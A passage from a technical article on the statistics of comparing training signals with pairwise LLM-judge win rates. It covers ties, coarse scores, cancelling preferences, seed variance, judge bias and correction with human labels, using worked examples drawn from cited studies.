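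√(1 − t) / (2√n)

With 60% ties and 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, while the usual binomial formula gives 1.6. The 52% result is therefore 2.0 standard errors from an even split, rather than 1.26.

The sign test reaches the same answer more directly. It ignores the ties and asks whether the decisive verdicts are evenly split:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) = 40 / √400 = 2.0

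The p-value is about 4.6% with this approximation and about 5.1% with an exact calculation. The result is borderline, but it is much stronger evidence of a preference than a p-value of 21%.

The binomial formula would be correct if someone had settled the 600 ties by tossing a coin. Something similar can happen when a study forbids ties and raters have to guess. If they guess at random on every pair they would have tied, detecting the 52% win rate with 90% power takes about 6,575 verdicts, compared with about 2,630 when ties are allowed. The RLAIF study did not allow ties, so guessing may have made its 50% and 52% win rates noisier. Guessing would have done little harm if the raters' guesses were better than chance, as in Davidson's model.

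Dropping ties leads to the same test as counting them as half-wins, but to a different win rate. In the example, A wins 55% of decisive verdicts, and 52% of all verdicts when ties count as half-wins. The 55% measures how often the judge prefers A when it picks a winner, while the 52% also reflects how often it sees no difference. A developer who decides in advance which preferences are too small to matter has to say which win rate the limit applies to. With 60% ties, a three-point margin over all verdicts is a 7.5-point margin over decisive ones.

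Lee's appendix appears to show that counting ties as half-wins makes small preferences harder to detect. The tenth-percentile margin is 13.3 points when ties are excluded and 10.5 points when they count as half-wins, and the stated number of judgments needed for 90% power rises from 186 to 300. But Lee's own formula gives 149 and 238 judgments. Even 238 is too high, because the formula calculates variance as if every verdict were decisive, and ties lower the variance.

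Correcting for this removes the difference in how much data the two methods need. If both margins describe pairs with the same tie rate, their ratio implies that about 21% of the verdicts were ties, which matches the rate Lee reports for close pairs. The half-win method then needs about 188 verdicts, of which about 148 are decisive. Dropping the ties requires 149 decisive verdicts, which also means collecting about 188 in total.

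Lee also tries counting every tie as a loss for one of the models. Lee intends this as a worst case, but it is a poor way to measure a preference. It would lower the win rate for the 220 wins, 180 losses and 600 ties from 52% to 22%.

### Coarse scores

In some evaluations, the judge scores each answer separately, and the researcher compares the scores afterwards. Two answers with the same score then tie, even if the judge could have told them apart side by side.

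Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied GPT-5's scores as a judge of answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 could give scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs tied. The reference scores that came with the dataset tied on only 16% of pairs.

Landesberg then showed the same judge 7,000 pairs directly and asked which answer was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the judge's scores had tied but the reference scores favoured one answer. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%. Accuracy rose with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. Most of these ties came from the scoring method, and the judge could distinguish the answers when it compared them directly.

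Landesberg took the stored reference scores as given, so "right" here only means agreement with another measurement. Direct comparison also did not always beat scoring. When the task was to pick the best of four answers and Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-5 and for a smaller judge. A comparison of two training signals is closer to the experiment where direct comparison did better.

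A finer scale is another possible remedy, but it works for some judges and not for others. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models score pairs of answers on scales of 1–5 and 1–10, and checked the scores against GPT-4's preferences. The published agreement rates make it possible to work out what became of the ties:

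| Judge and scale | Agreed with GPT-4 | Tied | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama 70B, the finer scale cut ties by about 15 points and raised agreement by about 11. For InternLM2.5 20B, it halved the number of ties, but agreement and disagreement rose by almost the same amount. InternLM2.5 20B had little hidden preference to recover, and the finer scale mostly replaced its ties with verdicts no better than chance.

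Researchers can also keep the coarse scale and average its scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Wang and colleagues tried this on a scale of 1–9. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the weighted averages identified the better answer in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B's scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the averages were right in 69% of those ties. Girrbach and colleagues found that this method matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores for most judges, with gains of up to five points in average accuracy.

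None of these methods can find a difference the judge cannot detect. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had two Gemini models judge written descriptions of flights in a simulated lunar lander. The models' scores tied on about half of all pairs, and the models were 7–10 points more accurate when they compared or ranked the descriptions than when they scored them. But every format was close to chance when the true outcomes were nearly equal. Yu also used the weaker judge's comparisons to train a lander, and that judge was right on only 53% of pairs where both flights crashed with nearly the same result.

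Landing a simulated spacecraft is very different from answering prompts, and the "true" outcome was a hand-written reward that included details the judges did not know about. Still, Landesberg's accuracy was also lowest for the smallest gaps. Both results are consistent with a judge whose accuracy falls towards 50% as the difference approaches zero.

When two training signals produce models that are close overall, direct comparison can therefore help a lot if the models' answers often differ clearly in quality but model A's is better only slightly more often. It will not help much if the two answers to every prompt are nearly equal in quality.

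Suppose that A's answer really is better on 53% of prompts, and the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with which model wrote the answer. A judge who is right a share q of the time, with ties counted as half right, shrinks the three-point margin to 3 × (2q − 1) points. In Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, q was 80.6% for direct comparison and 60.5% for scores. The measured margins would then be 1.8 and 0.6 points. Detecting them with 90% power would take about 7,500 prompts with direct comparison and 27,000 with scores, against 2,900 with a perfect judge. (Landesberg's pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, so the real numbers would probably be higher.)

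### Finer measures and a control for them

Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found the same problem in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. When the only measure was whether an agent succeeded, about 75% of comparisons tied. Giving credit for partial progress lowered the share of ties to 50%, and also considering how quickly the agents made progress lowered it to about 35%.

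But some preferences that appear when ties are broken are new rather than hidden by the original measure. Two agents that both finish a task are equally successful, and the faster one wins only because the researcher has decided that speed matters. Likewise, a judge used for training signals and told to break every tie might start to favour shorter answers or neater formatting. This preference would be real, but the developer might not care about it.

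Diaz also measured how often a method finds differences that don't exist, by treating two attempts at each task by the same model as if they came from different models. Researchers could add the same control to pairwise evaluations by mixing in pairs where one model wrote both answers. Neither side should have an overall advantage in these pairs, so an uneven result would reveal a fault in the procedure. If a judge names a winner in 96% of these pairs, the fact that it often names a winner in the other pairs is no evidence that the models differ in quality.

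### Preferences that cancel

An exact 50% win rate can hide two strong preferences in opposite directions. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts ask for code and the other half for fiction, and the judge never declares a tie. Model A wins 60% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the fiction comparisons. It wins 500 in total, an even split, but its win rate in each half is about 4.5 standard errors from 50%. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

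The even split is accurate here, because the true preference for this mix of prompts is 50%. But the opposing preferences cancel out only at this mix. If 70% of a developer's users write code, one model's true win rate against the other is 54%.

If researchers know the groups, the test is simple. They divide the difference between the two win rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

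For 60% and 40% with 500 prompts each, z is about 6.5. With more than two groups, they can add up the squared distances from the overall win rate p:

Q = Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − p)² / (p(1 − p))

If all groups share the same win rate, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. In the example, Q is 40, which is above the significance threshold of 3.84.

Both tests show only that the groups differ. Win rates of 60% and 52% can produce a large Q even though A is ahead in both groups. To claim opposed preferences, researchers should find one group significantly above 50% and another significantly below it. They also need to choose the groups before seeing the results, because searching through enough groupings will turn up a split by chance.

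Cancellation is much harder to detect when nobody knows the groups. With one verdict per prompt, a mixture of 60% and 40% prompts produces the same data as 1,000 fair coin tosses, so no statistical test can separate the two. Part of Lee's theory measures the evidence in an evaluation by the sum of the squared margins on each prompt. Squared margins don't cancel, so the theory implies that the preferences in the example are detectable. But the test in Lee's proof requires the direction of the preference on each prompt, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. Lee's practical formula uses the average margin, which is zero here, so the required number of verdicts is infinite.

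Repeated verdicts on the same prompt can reveal preferences that an even split hides. On a prompt where A's chance of winning is 60% or 40%, two independent judges agree 52% of the time, against 50% for coin tosses. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 6,575 prompts with two verdicts each. With ten verdicts per prompt, it takes only about 180 prompts, or 1,800 verdicts. If the preference differs between code and fiction prompts, and researchers separate the two groups in advance, 263 verdicts in each group give 90% power to detect that group's preference.

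Lee reports that preferences vary more between prompts in Chatbot Arena (variance 0.102) than in MT-Bench (0.066). But Arena prompts rarely repeat, so its figure mixes real differences between prompts with the randomness of single votes and can't be used to measure how much opposing preferences cancel out.

Preferences can also cancel out between people. Half of a model's users may prefer short answers and the other half long ones, on every kind of prompt. In MT-Bench, the human judges were unanimous on only 1,132 (62%) of the 1,814 pairs that Wang and colleagues considered. The disagreement on the other pairs could reflect lasting differences in taste, but it could also come from careless or uncertain judges.

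To separate the two, researchers need several verdicts from each person. Suppose that half the raters prefer model A 60% of the time and the other half prefer it 40% of the time. If 50 raters each judge 20 pairs, A's win rate will vary between raters about 1.8 times as much as it would by chance. The Q test, with raters as the groups, would detect this about 90% of the time. The total is still 1,000 verdicts, so researchers only have to also plan and record who judges what.

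The RLAIF study's tie on summaries may reflect opposing preferences that cancel out, because the AI-feedback model's summaries seemed more accurate but less coherent. Readers who care most about accuracy might prefer that model, while those who care most about style might prefer the one trained on human feedback. The win rate would be about 50% if the two groups were similar in size, but also if nobody had a preference.

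## Why can one training seed not settle the question?

The RLAIF study's tie on summaries could also come from luck in training. All the raters compared the same two models, and another pair trained on the same signals with different seeds might not have tied.

### The error that more prompts cannot reduce

Suppose researchers train K pairs of models with new seeds each time, and each pair has one model per signal. Every pair has its own win rate, w, which varies around the true preference, W. Let σ_s² be the variance of w from one pair to the next, σ_v² the variance of a single verdict on a given pair, and n the total number of verdicts, divided evenly between the pairs. The variance of the measured win rate is then

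σ_s²/K + σ_v²/n

which is the seed variance divided by the number of seed pairs, plus the verdict variance divided by the number of verdicts. Near an even split with no ties, σ_v² is about 1/4. The standard errors in the earlier examples come from the second term alone. (If every pair answers the same prompts, the error is a little larger, because the pairs also share the luck in the choice of prompts.)

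The table assumes that σ_s is three percentage points.

| Seed pairs | Total verdicts | Standard error from verdicts alone | Full standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |

With one pair, the full error never falls below three percentage points. If the true preference is 53%, about one pair in six will have a win rate below 50%. A study that trains such a pair will get the wrong answer no matter how many prompts it uses.

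Extra prompts can even make false claims more common. If the signals are equally good, a test that allows only for verdict noise will find a significant difference 36% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and 75% of the time with 10,000. The two models do differ, but it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the signals.

A study with one pair also cannot estimate σ_s. All its verdicts come from the same w, so a measured win rate of 52% is equally consistent with two signals that produce 52% in every run and with two equal signals whose win rate varies by a couple of points between runs. Resampling the prompts, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, captures only the verdict noise.

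### The same limit from Lee's formula

Lee's formula for correlated verdicts also applies to seeds, because all the verdicts on one pair of models share that pair's luck. Their correlation, ρ, is the share of a verdict's total variance that comes from seeds. Since the total is about 1/4, ρ is about 4σ_s². If a test needs n independent verdicts, the number it needs from a single pair of models is

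m = n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ)

Detecting a five-point margin at 90% power takes 1,051 verdicts if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.0001 between verdicts, it takes 1,174. It takes about 2,200 at a correlation of 0.0005 and about 19,400 at 0.0009. At 0.001, no number of verdicts is enough.

A seed standard deviation (σ_s) of only 1.6 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.001. The next table shows the limit for several values of σ_s.

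| Seed standard deviation | Correlation | Most that one pair's verdicts can be worth | Smallest detectable margin, 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1 point | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 3.2 points |
| 1.6 points | 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 3 points | 0.0036 | 278 | 9.7 points |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes unlimited prompts and a known seed variance. Each new pair of models raises the limit by the same amount, so ten pairs with a correlation of 0.001 can be worth up to 10,000 independent verdicts.

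### How far apart seeds can be

How much results vary between seeds depends heavily on the training recipe and on what researchers measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found large variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times on the same data and changed only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples.

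The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so the spread came from training rather than from random sampling of answers. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

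The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. That model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. If one run in three fails like this, a study that trains once per signal has a 44% chance of comparing a failed model with a good one. In that case, it would probably report a clear preference between two equal signals.

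Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many seeds each recipe needs with a version of the usual sample-size formula, in which σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect:

seeds per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ)²

With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, takes about 11 seeds per recipe at 90% power. Detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40. They could not run enough seeds for either.

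These numbers are very rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect might take as few as three seeds or as many as 400. The interval also assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful if the recipe sometimes fails outright.

One accuracy effect did survive, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008). The effect is smaller than the range across their three seeds, but replication made it detectable.

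Results from other training recipes vary much less between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, using rewards that differed in which tests a program had to pass. They ran three of these rewards with three seeds each. At 32 billion parameters, models that only had to pass the tests with small inputs solved 61.7% of problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, while models that had to pass every test solved 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. At 7 billion parameters, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

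This is also a tie between two training signals, but it is much more convincing than a tie from a single pair of models. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference extends about one point on either side of zero.

The tied models still failed in different ways. On hard problems, 17.3% of the programs from models trained with the looser reward ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% for the stricter reward. Wrong answers and crashes were less common with the looser reward, at 37.5% compared with 49.0%. The stricter reward's rate of wrong answers and crashes had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds, even though the same models' overall solve rate barely changed. The models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained showed the reverse pattern. Their accuracy varied widely, while the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Low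 variance between seeds on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee low variance on another.

### Two training signals with three seeds each

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared two rewards across training seeds and found that the seeds mattered more than the rewards. The study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when a correct decision also depended on the model's written reasoning.

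Mendi and Bent measured behaviour, not a win rate. They counted how often the decision changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, then subtracted how often it changed when they kept the first half of the reasoning. A positive difference suggests that the content of the reasoning affects the decision.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
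| With reasoning bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The means differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the three seeds per reward neither show that the bonus had an effect nor rule out a large one.

A study with one seed per reward would have produced one of nine possible pairs of results. The bonus reward leads in six of them, by as much as 0.180. The simpler reward leads in two, and the rewards tie at 0.110 in the other.

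For the simpler reward, the gaps from seeds 2 and 3 were both significantly different from zero (p = 0.0015 and p < 0.00001), but they had opposite signs. Testing each model on more examples would not have resolved this disagreement. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of rewards has to treat the training run, not the test example, as the unit of evidence.

Three seeds can also give a fairly clear answer. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model that reads images and text, fine-tuned it on example solutions that used tools, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They compared the full set of examples with a smaller subset chosen for longer reasoning before each tool use. Across three seeds, accuracy averaged 69.58% (standard deviation 0.19 points) with the subset and 67.47% (standard deviation 1.08 points) with the full set. The subset led with every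 seed, and the means and standard deviations imply that even its worst run beat the best full-set run.

This is good evidence, but it is close to the most that six models can provide. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, and only two put the three best models in the same group. A test based on shuffling the labels therefore can't give a p-value below 10%, however large the gap. With four models in each group, the minimum falls to about 3%. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 3% if we assume equal variances and 8% if we don't.

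The first pair of runs exaggerated the gap, showing a lead of 3.5 points while the other two seeds averaged about 1.4. This is common because researchers are more likely to follow up results that look promising, and results often look promising partly by luck.

Another comparison in the paper appears to use only one run of each recipe. The subset scored 69.75%, compared with 68.39% for randomly chosen examples of a similar type and length. That 1.36-point gap is not much larger than the standard deviation of the full-set runs, so it is weak evidence that the length of the reasoning before each tool call matters on its own.

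### The number of seeds a win rate needs

All four studies measured accuracy or behaviour, not pairwise win rates. A judge might be less sensitive to seed differences than a benchmark is, or might respond strongly to a small but consistent difference, such as one seed's model writing slightly longer answers to every prompt. The deviations above show how much seeds can matter, but researchers can't use them directly in a calculation about win rates.

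The calculation itself is easy to adapt. If each pair of models gets m verdicts, the number of pairs needed is

K = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_s² + 1/(4m)) / δ²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula has an extra factor of two because their σ describes the random variation of one model, while σ_s already includes that of both models. The table gives the number of pairs needed for 90% power, with 1,000 verdicts per pair and assumed values of σ_s.

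| Seed standard deviation | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 point | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 points | 5 | 14 | 31 |

Researchers who have to estimate the seed variance from the same pairs need about two more in each case. Every pair means two training runs, and at the largest scale a single run is expensive. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs without tools occupied 256 high-end processors for about 44 hours. Fourteen pairs would take 28 such runs, or more than 300,000 processor-hours, which goes a long way towards explaining why studies train once per signal. (Whether the next dollar should buy a seed or more prompts depends on their relative cost.)

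Training with more seeds also can't reduce the random errors that all runs share, and the differences between seeds don't reveal them. If every run uses the same preference labels, the choice of annotators affects all of them in the same way. If every run also uses the same reward model, they share its errors too. To account for these shared errors, researchers have to retrain the reward model for each run and, ideally, collect separate labels or at least divide the existing ones between runs.

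### Comparing a signal with itself

The most direct way to measure σ_s is a same-signal comparison. Researchers train two models on the same signal with different seeds, then compare them using the prompts and judge they plan to use for the two signals. Because the training signal is the same, any difference beyond verdict noise is due to chance in training.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two models trained on human feedback answer 1,000 prompts and one of them wins 54% of the comparisons. That is 2.5 standard errors from an even split, so the models really do differ. If a model trained on AI feedback then wins 52% against a model trained on human feedback, the result is smaller than the difference chance has already produced within one signal, and it is little reason to prefer AI feedback. Subtracting the verdict noise gives a rough estimate of the seed standard deviation:

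√(0.04² − 0.25/1,000) ≈ 3.7 points

A same-signal win rate close to 50% is less informative than one far from it, because even if the true σ_s were three points, about a quarter of same-signal pairs would have a win rate within one point of 50%. Showing that seeds don't matter therefore takes several small differences, though one large difference is enough to show that they do.

Researchers should run the control for both signals, because one may be much less stable than the other. The standard deviation across Mendi and Bent's seeds was 0.091 for the simpler reward and 0.024 with the bonus. Hu and colleagues' full-set runs varied more than five times as much as their subset runs. Testing only the steadier signal would underestimate the noise in a comparison between the two. Averaging the variances from the two controls estimates the variance for a pair with one model from each signal, as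 long as the random effects of the two models' seeds add together.

The control that Diaz used, in which one model supplies both answers, can't measure luck in training, because only one training run is involved.

### Twenty-five match-ups from ten models

Researchers with several models per signal can compare every model from one signal with every model from the other. Five models per signal give 25 match-ups from only ten independent models, so the match-ups are not independent repetitions. If one model is a failed run, it will do badly in all five of its match-ups.

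To see what the extra match-ups are worth, write the win rate of model i from signal A against model j from signal B as

w_ij = W + a_i − b_j + c_ij

Here a_i and b_j are the luck of each model, and c_ij is anything peculiar to that match-up, such as an A model that does unusually well against one particular B model. With S models per signal and all S² match-ups, the variance of the average is

(σ_a² + σ_b²)/S + σ_c²/S² + σ_v²/n

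If researchers instead pair the models one to one, the middle term is σ_c²/S and the others stay the same. Crossing the models therefore reduces only the effect of particular match-ups. That effect is probably small in a close comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model gives each model a single strength, and c_ij is then nearly zero when preferences are split almost evenly.

Suppose the combined seed variation of the two models has a standard deviation of three points, and c_ij is zero. With five models per signal, the standard error from seeds is 1.3 points, whether researchers run five match-ups or 25. Dividing the variance by 25 instead of five would give a standard error of 0.6 points and an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

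Crossing is still worth doing because it needs no extra training and lets researchers spread the same number of verdicts over more match-ups. But they have to treat each model as the independent unit when they calculate the uncertainty, for example by resampling whole models along with all their match-ups.

### When one seed is enough

One run is enough to show that something can happen. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training failures, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This run shows that a rising reward can accompany a worse model, but finding out how often that happens would take many seeds.

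A very large effect may not need replication either. Before fine-tuning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's main model did not reason in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions. Afterwards it did so about 98% of the time, a change that luck could not plausibly explain. The 12-point harmlessness gap in the RLAIF study is harder to judge. If each model's score had a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the steadier coding runs, the gap would be about 17 times the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. If the seed standard deviation were 4.4 points, as in the Greek models, the gap would be just under twice that of the difference.

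A team that has trained the same recipe many times can also use the seed variance from its earlier runs. If σ_s is 0.5 points, one new pair with 10,000 verdicts has a full standard error of 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect a three-point margin reliably. The old runs must closely resemble the new ones and have been measured in the same way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos warn that their own estimate is only an assumption when applied to another family of models.

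For a result near 50%, only this last approach helps, because changing the seed can easily shift the result by as much as the preference being measured. The RLAIF study did not report seed variance. With 1,000 independent comparisons, its 50% win rate on summaries had an uncertainty of ±3.1 points from verdicts alone. Assuming a standard deviation of one point across seeds raises this to ±3.7 points, and assuming three points raises it to ±6.6. In the latter case, the tie would be compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 43% to 57%. The near-tie on summaries in *RLTHF* came from newly trained models, so it adds another draw of the training seeds.

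## Why can one judge not settle the question?

Training more pairs of models averages out luck in training, but it doesn't correct errors in judging. If the same judge evaluates every pair and tends to favour longer answers, all the results shift in the same way. This systematic error can cancel a real preference or make one appear where none exists. Random mistakes are less dangerous because, although they make a preference look smaller than it is, enough extra verdicts will still reveal it.

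### How mistakes shrink a margin

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that model A wrote it in a share ½ + δ of pairs. The judge identifies the better answer with probability a, regardless of which model wrote it. It picks A's answer either by being right when A's is better or by being wrong when B's is better, so A's expected win rate is

a(½ + δ) + (1 − a)(½ − δ) = ½ + (2a − 1)δ

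Mistakes therefore multiply the margin by 2a − 1, the same factor as in the estimate based on Landesberg's pairs. A judge that is right 75% of the time halves the margin, so the study needs four times as many verdicts. The table shows how many verdicts the study needs when A's answer is better in 53% of pairs.

| Judge's accuracy | Measured margin | Verdicts for 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.0 points | 2,900 |
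| 90% | 2.4 points | 4,600 |
| 75% | 1.5 points | 11,700 |
| 60% | 0.6 points | 73,000 |

Even the judge in the last row puts A ahead on average, so mistakes of this kind only make the study more expensive. The situation changes when the judge is more accurate on one model's wins than on the other's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that covers this case. Let θ be the share of pairs in which A's answer is really better, q₁ the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and q₀ its accuracy on the pairs in which B's answer is better. With enough verdicts, the measured win rate approaches

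p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Suppose the judge is right on 75% of the pairs A should win and 80% of the pairs B should win. If A's answer is better in 54.5% of pairs, the measured win rate is 50%. The five-point gap in accuracy hides A's 4.5-point edge over an even split, and adding prompts would only make the tie look more certain. If the models were equally good, the same judge would give A a win rate of 47.5%. After 10,000 verdicts, that would be five standard errors below 50%, and researchers would wrongly conclude that B was better.

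### Asking the same judge again

A language-model judge can return different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often this happens by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Most pairs were much more stable, but for each judge the rate was above 20% on eight of the 29. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs, but similar answers may be the more relevant test for two training signals that nearly tie.

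Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero lowered the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of several verdicts also helped. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time required taking the majority of 11 verdicts.

The majority of 50 verdicts shows only which answer the judge picks most often, and that answer may be wrong. If we ignore ties, Yagubyan's figures also imply that unlimited repeated calls would reduce the variance of a win rate near 50% by at most 43%, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Using 75% more prompts would achieve the same reduction.

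The two judges' settled opinions matched on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since Yagubyan collected only 20 verdicts for each wording.

GPT-4o-mini also favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 pairs (p = 0.024). Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first, but the order is described as randomised. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have favoured its own work, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Calling the judge repeatedly would not remove either bias.

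### A bias that hides a real gain

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) constructs an example in which a judge's bias turns a real improvement into a tie. A student is building an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews, and adds instructions to make the feedback plainer. A language-model judge scores both versions out of 25 on 60 sessions. Because the data are synthetic, we know the plainer version is 1.5 points better. But it is also shorter, and the judge adds 1.3 points for each standard deviation of length.

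The judge scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then labelled 15 outputs from each version by hand and used the labels to correct the judge's scores. The corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This was fairly typical. Across 60 simulated datasets, the uncorrected gain averaged 0.24 points, and the correction changed the conclusion in about 63%.

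The judge had passed the usual check before the correction. Its agreement with the student's labels was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Agreement statistics mostly reflect how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones across the whole set, while a comparison of two models depends on a small difference between their average scores. A judge can separate good answers from bad ones and still add half a point to every answer from one model. Its scores also have little random noise, so the half point will readily be statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90.

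Training signals could easily differ in both the quality and the length of the answers they produce. For example, human feedback might produce slightly better but shorter answers than AI feedback. Human raters can also be biased toward longer answers, which is why the RLAIF study adjusted its ratings for length.

Another problem arises when the model that labelled the training data also judges the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found across several models and benchmarks that judges favour student models related to them. A model trained on AI feedback learns from the labeller's choices, so the labeller might give it extra wins as a judge and turn a real loss into a tie. The size of such effects is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) identified a confound in tests of whether judges favour their own answers, and estimated that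 removing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Arawjo's correction uses prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions. For a win rate, the judge gives verdicts on all N pairs, and people label n of them, chosen at random. Then

corrected win rate = H + λ(J_all − J_lab)

where H is A's win rate according to people on the labelled pairs, J_lab is its win rate according to the judge on those same pairs, and J_all is its win rate according to the judge on all N pairs. H is already free of the judge's bias. The judge's verdicts make it more precise by showing whether the labelled pairs happened to favour A more than the rest do. The weight λ is estimated from the data and is close to zero when the judge's verdicts reveal little about what people prefer.

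Suppose a judge picks A in exactly half of 5,000 pairs. People label 500 of those pairs and prefer A in 54%, while the judge picks A in 49% of the same 500. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, the best λ is about 0.5, and the corrected win rate is 54.5%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 58.4%. The human labels alone would give 54%, with an interval from 49.6% to 58.4%.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

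effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Near an even split, it equals 2a − 1 if the judge agrees with people at the same rate, a, whichever model they prefer. The 500 labels in the example are therefore worth about 645. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs, the same 500 labels would be worth about 1,180.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which may be enough to expose a large bias, but detecting a small preference takes far more. Without a judge, detecting a three-point margin with 90% power takes about 2,900 human labels. Adding unlimited verdicts from a judge reduces that to about 2,200 if the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, and to about 1,050 if it agrees 90% of the time. Researchers must also choose the labelled pairs at random and can't use them to improve the judge's instructions,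 because the judge would then look more accurate on those pairs than on the others.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that correction can save at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates. By Arawjo's formula, a judge must agree with people on about 85% of pairs to save half of the labels. The limit may not apply when a team training small models uses a stronger model as the judge, but a developer comparing two versions of its best model may not have a stronger judge.

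The other correction uses the judge's two accuracy rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues rearrange their formula to get

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

and estimate q₀ and q₁ from pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. In the earlier example, with accuracy rates of 75% and 80%, this turns the measured 50% back into 54.5%.

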